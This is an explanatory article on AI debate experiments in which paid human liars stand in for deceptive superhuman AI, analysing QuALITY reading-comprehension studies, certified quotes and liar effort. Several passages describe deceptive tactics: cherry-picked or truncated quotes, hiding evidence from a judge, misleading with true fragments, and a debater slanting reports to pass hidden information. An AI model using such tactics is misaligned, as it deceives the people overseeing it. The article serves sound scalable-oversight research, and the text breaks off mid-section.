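# Human liars as stand-ins for deceptive superhuman AI in debate experiments

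## What the human liar stands for in a debate experiment

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system that knows more than the people who check its work. Two copies of the system argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who could not have worked out the answer alone picks a winner. Researchers have no broadly superhuman, deliberately deceptive AI to test the method on, so some have used people instead. They hire two debaters and let both read material that the judge can't see. The honest debater defends the right answer, and the dishonest debater, or liar, is told to defend a wrong one. The liar stands in for a future AI that is very capable and willing to deceive. How much researchers can learn about such an AI from the experiment depends on how well a hired person can stand in for it.

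### The problem and the proposal

Companies train AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score a model's answers and training pushes the model toward answers that score well. This works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael gives the example of a big report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A rater who doesn't understand the science can't score the report properly, and training then rewards whatever sounds right. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the skills a task requires, including when the model is trying to mislead.

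*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AIs debate each other. Both agents see a question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Each agent's only aim is to win. In one example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge can decide without surveying every fact about both places, as long as each agent attacks the weakest part of the other's case and the exchange ends at a statement the judge can assess.

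The case for debate depends on what Irving and colleagues called their central claim, that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If they are right, each agent does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can, so training agents to win also trains them to be honest rather than to lie better. They offered some evidence for the claim but treated it as an empirical question to be settled separately for each setting.

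Neither agent has to lie in the game as they designed it, since both may choose the same answer. For experiments, though, they assigned one agent to be honest and the other to lie. They thought this especially useful with human players, because people may lean toward the truth in ways that a trained model would not. They also said that if the honest agent wins "against any liar", honesty is the optimal strategy. An experiment with a hired debater tests only one liar, and most of the difficulty is in generalizing from that result to all liars.

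### Building a judge who knows less

If the judge can't know the right answer, someone else must know it for the test to be scored. Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a solution she called sandwiching in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*. The experimenter picks a task on which the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less capable group supervises the model without the other group's help, and succeeds to the extent that it reproduces the more capable group's judgments. Bowman and colleagues ran an early version with an answer key in place of the more capable group. They thought debate was particularly well suited to sandwiching, because even a normally helpful model comes under pressure to find compelling evidence for a wrong answer when it has to defend one.

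*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used human debaters, most of them students from New York University's debate team, as "a proxy for future, powerful AI systems". The experiment gave the debaters information that the judge lacked, to make them more expert than the judge. Irving and colleagues (2018) had suggested this method, which they described as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

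The information was a short story. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) built *QuALITY*, a set of 6,737 multiple-choice questions about texts averaging some 5,000 tokens (words and pieces of words). They wanted questions that nobody could answer by skimming, so they gave five people 45 seconds with the text to try each one. If most of the five got it wrong and careful readers got it right, the question went into a hard subset, which contains about half of the questions. On a fresh sample, the majority vote of three careful readers matched the answer key 93.5% of the time, and 89.1% on the hard questions. The key therefore has a little noise, which limits how well any judge can score.

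Michael and colleagues took hard questions about science fiction stories and reduced the options to two: the correct answer, and the incorrect one that earlier readers had most often picked as the best distractor. The debaters could read the whole story. The judge saw only their arguments and certified quotes, which the debate software guarantees are verbatim. Since the stories are fiction, general knowledge is almost no help, and the judges depended on the debaters. Before the debate began, judges put the probability of each answer between 45% and 55% in 91% of cases.

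However, the design doesn't reproduce a gap in reasoning ability. The liar has read one story that the judge hasn't, but need not be any cleverer than the judge. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell how their result would apply to larger gaps in knowledge, or to gaps in reasoning and persuasion skills.

Judges' accuracy in debates doesn't by itself show whether the second debater helped. The experimenters therefore added a comparison condition, consultancy, in which the judge questions a single expert who defends the correct answer half of the time and the incorrect answer the other half. They meant it as a worst-case version of RLHF, where one human also faces one unreliable expert with nobody there to object. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) still uses this comparison, applying it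 to the scores that a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), which uses the wider setup, debate about scientific and technological discoveries helped human judges but had mixed results for AI judges.

### Where a hired person may fall short

A paid human liar might be weaker than a capable misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) in five respects.

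1. A person has limited time and patience for any one lie. A model can draft and discard arguments for as long as someone pays for the computing.
2. The person can't forge evidence that the software certifies, whereas an AI at work in the world may produce or control the very documents and data that a judge would want to check. Irving and colleagues warned that debate only works if the material revealed to the judge "cannot be a lie".
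3. Nobody has trained the person against judges. The system that Bowman, in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describes would train AI debaters by reinforcement learning on the judge's confidence in their answer.
4. The person may dislike lying and do it half-heartedly. A misaligned model need have no such scruple.
5. The person is roughly as skilled as the honest opponent, because experimenters draw both from the same pool. If one debater is much stronger, Irving and colleagues noted, it may be able to tell lies that the other can't refute.

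A difference between the human liar and the AI isn't necessarily a flaw in the experiment. Debate proposals usually put copies of the same model on both sides, so a match between equals is roughly what the designers intend. If future debate software also verifies quotes, the AI can't forge them either. Researchers need to check each difference separately, first for whether it would exist in the system people intend to build, and then for how much it affects the judge.

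### What a weak liar does to the measured accuracy

Let A(h, d) be the judge's accuracy when the honest debater uses strategy h and the liar uses strategy d, with the judge, rules and questions held fixed. A strategy is a complete way of debating, including which passages to quote, what to concede and how to answer a challenge. An experiment measures the average of A(h, d) over the strategies its participants happened to use.

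For a fixed honest debater h, let W(h) be the lowest accuracy that any liar can produce. By definition, W(h) ≤ A(h, d), the accuracy observed with liar d. An experiment with a weak liar therefore overstates how accurate debate with that honest debater would be in the worst case.

But the honest debater can improve too. At an equilibrium, neither debater can do better by changing only their own strategy. Since one gains exactly what the other loses, accuracy at equilibrium equals the highest accuracy the honest debater can guarantee. This is V, the highest value of W(h) over all h, including random mixtures of strategies. Both A(h, d) and V are at least as large as W(h), but the definitions don't determine which of them is larger.

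Some invented accuracies make this concrete:

| | Weak liar | Strong liar |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest debater | 80% | 60% |
| Best honest debater | 95% | 72% |

Suppose the experiment pairs the ordinary honest debater with the weak liar and finds 80% accuracy. Replacing the weak liar with the strong one lowers accuracy to 60%. The honest debater then has a reason to improve, which raises accuracy to 72%. This is the equilibrium because neither debater would gain by switching back. Accuracy would rise to 95% if the liar returned to the weak strategy, and fall to 60% if the honest debater returned to the ordinary one. The experiment therefore overstated equilibrium accuracy by 8 points, much less than the 20-point drop from changing the liar alone.

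If the 72% were 88% instead, the experiment would still yield 80%, and the strong liar would still bring the ordinary honest debater down to 60%. But the equilibrium would be 88%, so the experiment would *understate* it by 8 points, even though its liar is as weak as before.

The general relation is

A(h, d) − V = [A(h, d) − W(h)] − [V − W(h)].

The first bracket is the liar's shortfall, meaning the points the liar could have gained but didn't, and the second is the honest debater's. In the invented example these are 20 and 12 points, or 20 and 28 after the change. An experiment's accuracy figure is too optimistic, relative to equilibrium play, when the liar's shortfall is larger.

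V is the right target if both sides become good at the game, and at least one plan for using debate depends on that. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines an argument that an AI trained through debate wouldn't sabotage research, and the first of its four key claims is that the AI has become good at debating. If the honest side lags behind in training, the relevant number falls toward W(h). Formal guarantees also concern worst cases. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) restates a theorem in which one honest strategy wins at least two times in three against *every* opposing strategy. An experiment with a couple of dozen human debaters couldn't establish a claim about every opposing strategy.

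Irving and colleagues ran one small experiment with a liar close to the strongest the game allowed. Two programs saw a picture of a handwritten digit, and each claimed a digit. They took turns revealing single pixels, six in all, to a fixed image classifier, which judged between the claims. Before each move, the programs searched through thousands of possible continuations and scored them with the same classifier. The classifier was right on 88.9% of pictures when the liar had to commit to one wrong digit at the start. Accuracy fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit and any wrong guess by the classifier counted as a win for the liar. The pictures and the classifier were the same in both versions, so the 14.5-point drop came from giving the liar more freedom. This is a toy experiment, but it shows how far the result can depend on what the liar is able to do.

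There is no such search with human liars. Michael and colleagues acknowledged that their debaters may therefore have missed strong dishonest strategies that break debate at equilibrium, because the debaters are "not able to figure them out, or give up too easily". They added that such failures are hard to find in the transcripts, because the analyst would have to think of a better lie and then guess whether the judge would have believed it.

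The honest debater's failures are much easier to find than the liar's, because someone can go back to the story and locate the passage that the debater should have quoted. Michael and colleagues could therefore report that the honest debater had underused the evidence in 46% of the debates that judges got wrong. An error analysis of this kind mostly measures the second bracket, so it will tend to suggest that debate can only get better with more skilled debaters. That might be true, but the first bracket can't be measured from the transcripts.

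### Level and contrast

A weak liar inflates judge accuracy under debate, but experimenters often put more weight on accuracy under debate minus accuracy under consultancy. A weak liar doesn't necessarily inflate this difference, because half of the consultants are also liars, and weak ones raise accuracy under consultancy too.

Let H be the judge's accuracy when the consultant defends the correct answer and D the accuracy when the consultant defends the incorrect one. Accuracy under consultancy is then (H + D)/2. Suppose a stronger liar lowers accuracy under debate by *a* points and lowers D by *c* points, but doesn't change H. The difference between debate and consultancy accuracy then changes by *c*/2 − *a*. Debate's advantage shrinks if *a* is more than half of *c*, and otherwise stays the same or grows.

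In the original table, H is 90% and D is 50% for the weak liar. Consultancy scores 70% and debate scores 80%, so the contrast between them is 10 points. Suppose that for the strong liar D falls to 20%, which lowers consultancy to 55%, and debate settles at its equilibrium of 72%. The contrast is then 17 points, so the experiment with the weak liar overstated debate's score by 8 points and understated the contrast by 7.

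Michael and colleagues also replaced their human debaters with GPT-4, the strongest model they had in 2023. GPT-4 consultants defending the wrong answer fooled judges only 13% of the time, compared with 40% for human consultants. Judges were therefore more accurate in consultancy with GPT-4 (80%) than with people (74%). Their accuracy in GPT-4 debates was 78%, so debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. The comparison doesn't isolate lying, since GPT-4 also debated poorly when honest, quoting little and repeating itself. Still, debate's advantage was smaller with the weaker liars, the opposite of what one would expect if weak liars simply made debate look good.

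A developer choosing between debate and consultancy, which uses a single adviser, needs to know the difference in accuracy between them. To decide whether to act on a debate's verdict, the developer needs to know how accurate debate itself is. With the strong liar in the invented example, debate is 17 percentage points more accurate than consultancy, but 28 in 100 of its verdicts are still wrong.

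## How hard the paid human debaters tried

The simplest reason a human liar might argue weakly is a lack of effort. A hired debater could read the story once, write down the first plausible case for the wrong answer and collect the fee. Three experiments with human debaters, all using *QuALITY* questions, recorded enough about pay, time and working conditions to check whether something like this happened. Two were run in 2022 with arguments by freelance writers, and the third is the 2023 experiment with university debaters.

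### Freelance writers with minutes per argument

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers through the freelancing site Upwork. They chose the writers from 112 applicants, using a paid trial in which candidates wrote ten arguments about a practice story. In the main task, a writer read a story and, for each question about it, argued for one assigned answer in at most 500 characters and attached one to three excerpts from the text. Judges saw an argument for each answer side by side, neither written in reply to the other.

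Writers earned $18 per story plus a bonus for every judge who chose their answer. The bonus was 10 cents if the answer was right and 50 cents if it was wrong, because a convincing case for a wrong answer is harder to write. Bonuses averaged $7.43 per story, and writers made about $21 an hour after Upwork's fees. The writers who argued for wrong answers were experienced and had beaten most of the other applicants for the job.

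But the debaters worked fast. Parrish and colleagues estimated that they spent an hour on each story, which came with 14 questions on average. That's about four minutes per argument, including the reading. Bowman says the stories take tens of minutes to read, so a writer who spent 20 minutes reading had less than three minutes left for each argument.

The bonus was too small to make working much more slowly worthwhile. Writers earned roughly $25 per story before fees, so they could make 50 cents in a little over a minute by moving on to the next story. Five judges read each argument in the round that set the bonuses, so a lie that convinced all five earned $2.50 more than a lazier one that convinced none, or about six minutes' pay. The writers also didn't learn which answer was correct until the judges' results came back. Having read the story, they could presumably tell most of the time,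 but on a close question they couldn't be sure which bonus they could earn.

The writers seem not to have done all they could to persuade the judges. Judges were 4.2 percentage points more likely to choose an answer for each extra excerpt attached to it, yet writers attached an average of 2.4 excerpts when they could have attached three. Answers with more support in the story may have been given more excerpts, in which case adding excerpts to a weak answer wouldn't have helped. But a debater determined to win would have tried it, and honest writers didn't always attach three either.

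The 194 judges, recruited on the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, had 90 seconds to look at the arguments, the excerpts and the story. For comparison, they judged some questions with only the story and excerpts, and others with only the story. They did best with excerpts and no arguments. For about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had picked out the same wrong answer as tempting. On those questions, judges scored 68.0% with the story alone, 73.3% with the story and excerpts, and 71.7% with the story, excerpts and arguments.

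Because two isolated arguments are barely a debate, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added a round of rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They hired new writers on Upwork (the paper gives both ten and twelve as the number) to attack the arguments from the first experiment. The base pay was again $18 per story, and most writers again reported spending about an hour on each. For each judge who picked their answer, writers now earned a bonus of 20 cents if the answer was right and 75 cents if it was wrong. Writers defending a wrong answer also got the 75 cents when a judge abstained, so they could earn it by making the judge unsure. Between two rounds of writing, the writers could see how many of three judges had sided with them on each question.

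This time the judges were the best 16 of 32 from a pilot, and they had up to five minutes per judgment with the story at hand. They answered correctly 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with arguments, and 72.2% after the rebuttals. Wrong answers rose from about 17% to between 20% and 21%, and the rest were abstentions. None of these differences was statistically significant. When Parrish and colleagues changed the judges' bonuses so that it paid to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, the arguments no longer raised the error rate.

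### Arguments scored against the best a reader could think of

The two-turn experiment is also the only one of the three that tried to measure how close the writers came to their best. Four of the researchers read four randomly chosen stories in full and scored every argument from 1 to 10, with two raters per question. A 10 meant the best possible argument. Raters marked an argument down if they could think of a more convincing one for the same answer, so an argument didn't lose points just for defending a wrong answer.

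| | Defending the right answer | Defending the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| First argument | 7.5 | 7.2 |
| Rebuttal | 7.9 | 7.1 |

Liars' arguments were rated lower than honest writers' arguments, but the gap was smaller than the 1.3 to 1.8 points by which two raters typically disagreed about the same argument. If the liars had been slacking while the honest writers worked, the gap should have been larger. Some of it may not reflect effort. Parrish and colleagues pointed out that there are more ways to mislead than to be accurate, so a rater reading a dishonest argument is more likely to have a different one in mind and to mark the writer down for not choosing it. They concluded that the arguments were of reasonably high quality given the constraints of the task, which seems fair on this evidence.

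However, an average of 7 out of 10 also means that the raters could often think of a better lie, even though they weren't professional deceivers and had a lot of arguments to get through. A model with time to write a few hundred drafts could improve on the lies too.

The scale has a more serious limit. An argument gets a 10 when two human readers can't think of a better one, so writers lose no points for missing a devastating argument for the wrong answer if the readers miss it too. The ratings compare the writers' work with what people can readily imagine, but the worry about AI liars is that they may find arguments people don't imagine. This problem is worse because there are more ways to mislead, and so more dishonest arguments that neither the writers nor the readers considered.

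The raters also noticed that a liar's chances depended heavily on the question. When the text plainly settled the answer, writers defending the wrong one took facts out of context or just lied, and the raters thought they were at a strong disadvantage. On other questions, such as those about a story's mood, both answers were arguable and the two sides looked evenly matched. An extra hour of work would probably help a liar little on the settled questions, at least against an honest opponent who can quote the relevant line. It might help more on the arguable ones, but there the liar is also less clearly lying.

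### Why hurried liars didn't make debate look good

Debate failed to help in the 2022 experiments, even though the liars spent only a few minutes on each argument. One might expect such hurried liars to make debate look more effective than it is.

This is partly because the honest writers were just as hurried. They worked from the same stories at the same rate of pay, with a smaller bonus. By the earlier formula, the error in an experiment's accuracy figure is the liar's shortfall minus the honest debater's, and low pay per argument increases both shortfalls.

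The judges also didn't need the debaters very much. They could look at the story themselves, and in the two-turn experiment they got about three quarters of the questions right that way. A judge who can skim the text may do better to ignore both debaters, since one of them is paid to mislead. Of 91 judges who answered a survey after the single-turn experiment, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or had given up on them after finding them too misleading.

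Michael and colleagues think their experiment came out differently because their judges couldn't look at the story themselves, the judges could ask questions, and the debate could always go on for another round. The possibility of another round meant that debaters had to expect a challenge to whatever they said, whereas a writer in 2022 faced one rebuttal at most. They don't regard the accuracy figures as comparable, because the experiments differed in what judges could see and how questions were sampled. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the rise from 72% to 84% to better debaters or worse liars.

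The null results rule out the idea that lazy liars guarantee a good score for debate, but they don't establish that the liars were strong. Michael and colleagues changed the format, the judges' access to the story and the participants at once, so we don't know how the freelancers would have done under the later rules.

### University debaters in 2023

The people in the 2023 experiment had more practice at arguing and more time to argue. Julian Michael says in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that his group hired half of the New York University debate team. Of the 19 participants, 12 were undergraduates from the team with at least a year of competitive debating experience. Six belonged to the research group, and the last was a master's student who had spent six years studying Jewish legal argumentation. All 19 were recruited as both debaters and judges, and nobody judged two questions about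 the same story.

The judge began each debate by reading the question and stating a probability for each answer. The two debaters then wrote opening statements at the same time. Then the judge, the first debater and the second debater took turns. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn (around 125 words), including up to 250 characters of certified quotes. The judge could ask for clarification or particular passages, updated the probabilities each round, and decided when to stop, losing a few points for each extra round. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. A liar therefore wrote only a few hundred words, but had to keep the story consistent under questioning without knowing when the judge would stop.

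Several details of the experiment suggest that the liars worked at it:

- The software held back each speech until both debaters had submitted theirs. Dishonest debaters often took longer to write, and judges could otherwise have used the delay to spot them.
- Between them, the two debaters used 1,319 of the 1,500 characters they were allowed per round, or 88%.
- Everyone learned the correct answer after each debate and filled in a form about what had gone well or badly. The group also met regularly to go over debates that had gone wrong.
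- Data collection ran from February to August 2023, after pilots that had started the previous autumn. Bowman, one of the researchers, called it "a fairly intensive many-month effort".

Bowman inferred from all this work that there may be little easy accuracy left to gain on *QuALITY*. That may be right, but the months of work he describes went into helping judges find the truth, not into looking for better lies. The published advice from the group's meetings shows the same imbalance. Of nine tips for consultancy, six are for the judge alone, two are for both judge and consultant, and one is for the dishonest consultant. That last tip, which is quite good, is to tell a judge who asks for evidence for the other answer that there is none, or to play along if the judge is getting suspicious. But the liars had only a little coaching of this sort, and limited practice. With 154 debates and 19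 participants, each person played the liar about eight times on average.

The rewards were modest too. Michael and colleagues kept separate leaderboards for judges, honest debaters and dishonest debaters, and asked participants to maximize their average score. Judges earned the same hourly wage whatever they scored. A leaderboard may still motivate competitive debaters well, perhaps better than 50 cents would.

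The leaderboard's scoring was a bit odd, however, because it could rank a liar who never fooled the judge above one who did so in half of all debates. A debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability that the judge gave to that debater's answer. A perfect win scores 0, a judge who stays at 50% gives each debater −1, and the penalty grows steeply as the probability approaches zero. Suppose a bold liar leaves the judge at 95% for the wrong answer in half of the debates and at 5% in the other half. That liar's average score is about −2.2. A cautious liar who always leaves the judge at 30% for the wrong answer scores about −1.7 and so ranks higher.

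Participants may not have realized this, and some people just like to win. But anyone who followed the instructions exactly had a reason to avoid risky lies, and the experiment's main result is based on verdicts. A deceptive AI that wanted one particular falsehood accepted would have no such reason. Barnes, a researcher recruiting people to test OpenAI's debate rules, had considered bringing in more people or "offering prizes for dishonest wins" as a possible next step if a small group of adversarial testers found no fundamental problem.

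### One liar at work

Michael and colleagues published a few transcripts that they found interesting, and one shows a liar losing a debate they might have won. It was picked to illustrate a point, so it may not be typical. The debaters argued about why Pashkov, a Russian spy in the story "The Cool War", sold small arms to some Cubans. The correct answer is that he wanted a scapegoat for his own plans, but the liar had to argue that Pashkov wanted the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans.

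After the opening statements, the judge put 70% on the liar's wrong answer. The honest debater then explained the plot more fully, and the judge moved to 60% for the right answer and asked both sides for more. In the last round, the honest debater quoted a line in which Pashkov leaves an invoice, taken from the Cubans, on the seat of a stolen car. The liar didn't respond to this and only copied out part of a passage the judge had requested, up to the quote limit, without adding any argument. In the copied lines Pashkov pockets the invoice, which supports the honest debater's account. The judge went to 99% for the correct answer, remarking that the liar hadn't contested any of the other side's evidence.

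It's easy to think of a better argument. The liar could have claimed that Pashkov made the sale to stir up trouble near the United States, and framed his customers only later, when he needed a distraction. The judge might not have believed this, given how specific the evidence about the invoice was, and the honest debater might have had an answer ready.

The same question appears in the published consultancies, with a consultant defending the wrong answer. The consultant's opening is almost word for word the liar's opening from the debate, with more quotes added. The liar lost the debate with this text, but when the consultant used it with no opponent, the judge failed to reach the right answer. Reusing it saved effort, and it was evidently good enough to mislead someone who couldn't read the story. This also suggests that people reuse an old lie when it still works instead of writing a new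 one.

### What the error analysis could count

There is reason to be cautious about debate's lead over consultancy, 84% to 74%, even before considering how good the liars were. The lead rests on 154 debates and 96 consultancies and is only just significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after adjusting for who was judging), with a rough 95% interval from about zero to 21 points. The two conditions also didn't run in parallel, because the researchers only came up with consultancy in June 2023, four months into data collection. The mix of participants changed over that time.

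To learn why judges went wrong, Michael and colleagues read the debates and consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict and tagged each with the errors they found. A debate could have several tags. The judges' 84% accuracy in 154 debates implies about 24 wrong verdicts, and every percentage in the published table for debates matches a whole number out of 24. The honest debater had underused the evidence in 11 of these debates (46%). The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater in nine, the liar exploited a false intuition of the judge's in seven, and the judge stopped after a single round in six.

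The table groups errors under the data, the judge, the honest debater and subtleties of the question. It has no heading for errors by the liar, but one would have been of little use because the liar won all 24 debates. Nobody tagged the errors in the roughly 130 debates that the liar lost, where a liar's mistakes matter most.

This selection matters because the mistakes that researchers looked for could have lowered judges' accuracy by only a few points, while those they didn't look for could have raised it by much more. If the honest debater had found the missing evidence in all 11 debates, and this had changed the verdict every time, judges would have been right in 141 of 154 debates, or 92%. That is a gain of at most 7 points, and it is close to the 92.5% that Michael and colleagues estimated as the ceiling, given the ambiguous questions in the set. But if a better lie would have won one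 in five of the debates the liar lost, there would have been 26 more wrong verdicts, and accuracy would have dropped to 68%. The one in five is invented, and the true figure could be near zero.

Michael and colleagues themselves noted that dishonest debaters would improve along with honest ones, and that only further experiments could settle the balance.

The results for individual judges are also ambiguous. The two most accurate judges judged 36 debates between them and got every one right, and everyone in the top half scored at least 90%. Maybe some people are very hard to fool when a second expert is present, or maybe the liars, with about eight attempts each, hadn't worked out what these judges would fall for. A team could investigate by giving new debaters the transcripts of debates the liar lost, letting them spend as long as they like on a different lie, and paying well for any lie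 that beats the honest debater in front of a new judge. This would give a lower bound on what the original liars missed, but it would only count lies that people can find.

### A stronger liar in the same experiment

We can use the consultancy results to work out how a better liar might change the experiment's two main numbers. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time, so judges were right in 60% of those sessions. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so if half of the consultants were honest, judges were right in about 88% of the honest sessions, because (88 + 60)/2 = 74.

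In a hypothetical case, a liar works much harder, wins 70% of dishonest consultancies, and lowers judges' accuracy in debates from 84% to 75%. The 70% and 75% are invented, and judges' accuracy with honest consultants stays the same.

| Judge accuracy | 2023 experiment | Stronger liar (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Honest consultant | 88% (inferred) | 88% |
| Dishonest consultant | 60% | 30% |
| All consultancies | 74% | 59% |
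| Debate | 84% | 75% |
| Debate minus consultancy | 10 points | 16 points |

The level has fallen by 9 points while the contrast has grown by 6, the same pattern as in the earlier invented example. The contrast would drop below the original 10 points only if debate accuracy fell below 69%.

Whether effort would hurt consultancy more than debate depends on how the liar uses it. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. A consultant who works harder at hiding that evidence should win more often, since nobody else is there to produce it. In a debate, the opponent has read the same story and can quote the passage, so hiding it better helps the liar much less. Judges might also come to distrust all consultants once liars got better, which would lower the 88% and increase the contrast further.

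A liar could instead spend the extra hours looking for a reading of the story that the honest debater can't refute. Such a reading would work in a debate as well as in a consultancy. If it lowered debate accuracy to 65% in the example, the contrast would shrink to 6 points.

Judges can have low accuracy overall and still do considerably better after debates than after consultancies. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, where the AI model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, human judges finished at 57.6% accuracy after debates and 48.8% after consultancies. The 9-point difference is close to the 10 points in the 2023 experiment, but accuracy was 26 points lower. A model doesn't get bored of lying, but that probably isn't why the judges did so much worse. The researchers had arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic,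 and the debaters had no hidden story from which to provide verified quotes.

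## Quotations that no debater can forge

In the reading debates, a liar can't make up a passage and show it to the judge as part of the story, because the software checks every quote. An AI working in a laboratory or a company might face no such check. This difference is a reason to distrust the human results only if the people who eventually use debate can't check the evidence either.

### How certified quotes work

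In the 2023 experiment, the software highlights each certified quote in yellow, so the judge knows it's verbatim. The judge has only the debater's word for everything else in a speech. A panel beside the transcript lists the quotes in the order they appear in the story, which helps the judge see how they fit together.

The stories average 27,700 characters, and each debater can quote 250 characters per round, so a round of debate can reveal up to about 1.8% of an average story. The two debaters together quoted 362 new characters per round, and by the end the judge had seen 3.5% of the story on average. A consultant gets the whole 500 characters, and consultancies last longer, so judges there saw 5.8%, but they were still wrong more often than debate judges. Michael and colleagues suspect that consultants quote more because judges have little reason to believe them otherwise. In a debate,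 a claim gains some credibility when a well-informed opponent fails to refute it.

The experimenters also kept only questions that careful readers had marked as needing more than a sentence or two of context. A single quote therefore rarely settles which answer is right, and the liar can usually dispute what the quotes mean.

Highlighting only helps if the judge pays attention to it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), which uses a similar system, an AI judge at first believed unverified quotes as much as verified ones. After the researchers rewrote its instructions, the judge gave less weight to either side's quotes when they were changed to unverified. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) uses an adapted version of those instructions, which defines a verified quote as an exact match with the article and tells the judge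 not to trust anything else, including text in ordinary quotation marks.

### What the "Cool War" judge never saw

Certification rules out invented text, but a liar can still leave things out, quote a line out of context, or make false claims about the rest of the story. All three happened in the sessions on "The Cool War", where the liar had to argue that Pashkov armed the Cubans to cause trouble for the Americans, when Pashkov really wanted a scapegoat.

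The liar's best evidence is a genuine quotation from the story. Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The yellow highlighting guarantees only that he says this in the story, and he may not mean it, because he is a spy talking to people he will soon frame. When GPT-4 argued both sides, both debaters quoted this line. One said it showed Pashkov creating a diversion for his own plans, and the other said it showed that he wanted to hurt the Americans. The judge pointed out that they had used the same quote and stayed at 50%.

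In the human debate, the honest debater opened by quoting a passage in which two arrested Cuban agents blame "a fat little Russian" for framing them, and later added the sentence about the invoice in the stolen car.

The consultancy judge asked a very good question but still saw neither the framing claim nor the invoice sentence. After four turns from the consultant, the judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use to support the other answer, and demanded it in yellow. The consultant seemed to cooperate and quoted the report of the arrests. But the certified excerpt stopped mid-sentence, fewer than 20 words before the exchange about the framing, because the consultant had used most of that turn's allowance to quote Pashkov talking to a surgeon about his face. In the next turn, the consultant quoted Pashkov's arrival at the hospital, starting fewer than 30 words after the invoice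 sentence.

The judge then asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, a tactic from the group's feedback sessions. Neither passage mentions the Cubans. After eleven turns from the consultant, the judge chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence, remarking that the consultant might be hiding evidence. We can't tell from the transcript whether the consultant cut the quote short on purpose. Either way, the liar won without forging any certified text, even though the judge was suspicious and asked for the right thing.

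The consultant also got around the quote limit by pasting long stretches of dialogue as ordinary text. The judge called these "free quotes" and tolerated them for a while before banning them. They looked like real passages, but the software hadn't verified them, so a bolder consultant could have inserted a line that wasn't in the story.

Claims about what the story *doesn't* contain are harder to check. In the GPT-4 debate, the liar wrote that the text had no explicit evidence that the Cubans were merely scapegoats. No excerpt can prove such a claim, and the judge would have to read the rest of the story to check it. An opponent who knows the story can disprove it with one quote, and the honest GPT-4 debater quoted a line about the invoice two rounds later. A consultant who makes the same claim has no opponent to answer it.

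*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) had already suggested this remedy. Its system, GopherCite, supports an answer with a single quote, which might be cherry-picked, so the paper proposes an adversary that answers a misleading quote with further quotes. The judge needs the honest debater to point out what a quote omits, and the honest debater needs certified quotes to show it.

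### How much a liar can do with true material

An AI can mislead people without inventing facts. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had AI models discuss conspiracy theories with people who were unsure about them (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026). Belief rose by about 12 points on a 100-point scale when GPT-4o argued for a theory and was free to lie, and by 4.6 points when its instructions required accurate arguments.

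The effect fell by almost two thirds, partly because the model didn't really argue for the theory in about 15% of the conversations under the accuracy rule. In those conversations, it often ended up arguing against the theory. When it did keep trying to argue for the theory, it retained 64% of the effect. A determined liar might therefore lose only about a third of its persuasive power by giving up most false claims. These conversations had no opponent, so they resemble consultancy more than debate.

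*Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes how to build a misleading account from true fragments by choosing what to include and how to divide and order it. It also describes a monitor that requires the conclusion to follow necessarily from a single accurate post. A judge in the reading debates couldn't use a rule this strict, because Michael and colleagues deliberately picked questions that no single passage settles. The judge has to combine excerpts, which a liar can exploit.

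Judges also can't treat a weak quote as a sign of lying. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions and support each claim with exact wording from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 attached a verbatim quote to 98.0% of its claims, but an AI judge found that the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. Most of the others had partial support. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the fully supported share rose to 85.1%. The model, which nobody had asked to mislead anyone, had usually just quoted too little of the available evidence.

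Holland and colleagues raise a different problem, which judge accuracy wouldn't reveal because it can arise even when the judge reaches the right verdict. A debater whose reports are all accurate enough to win can still slant them slightly to convey information about an unrelated matter. In their model, the amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

### When the judge can check only a few claims

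Checking every quote from a short story takes almost no effort. In other settings, a judge may be able to check only a few claims, and one might expect a few checks to be better than none.

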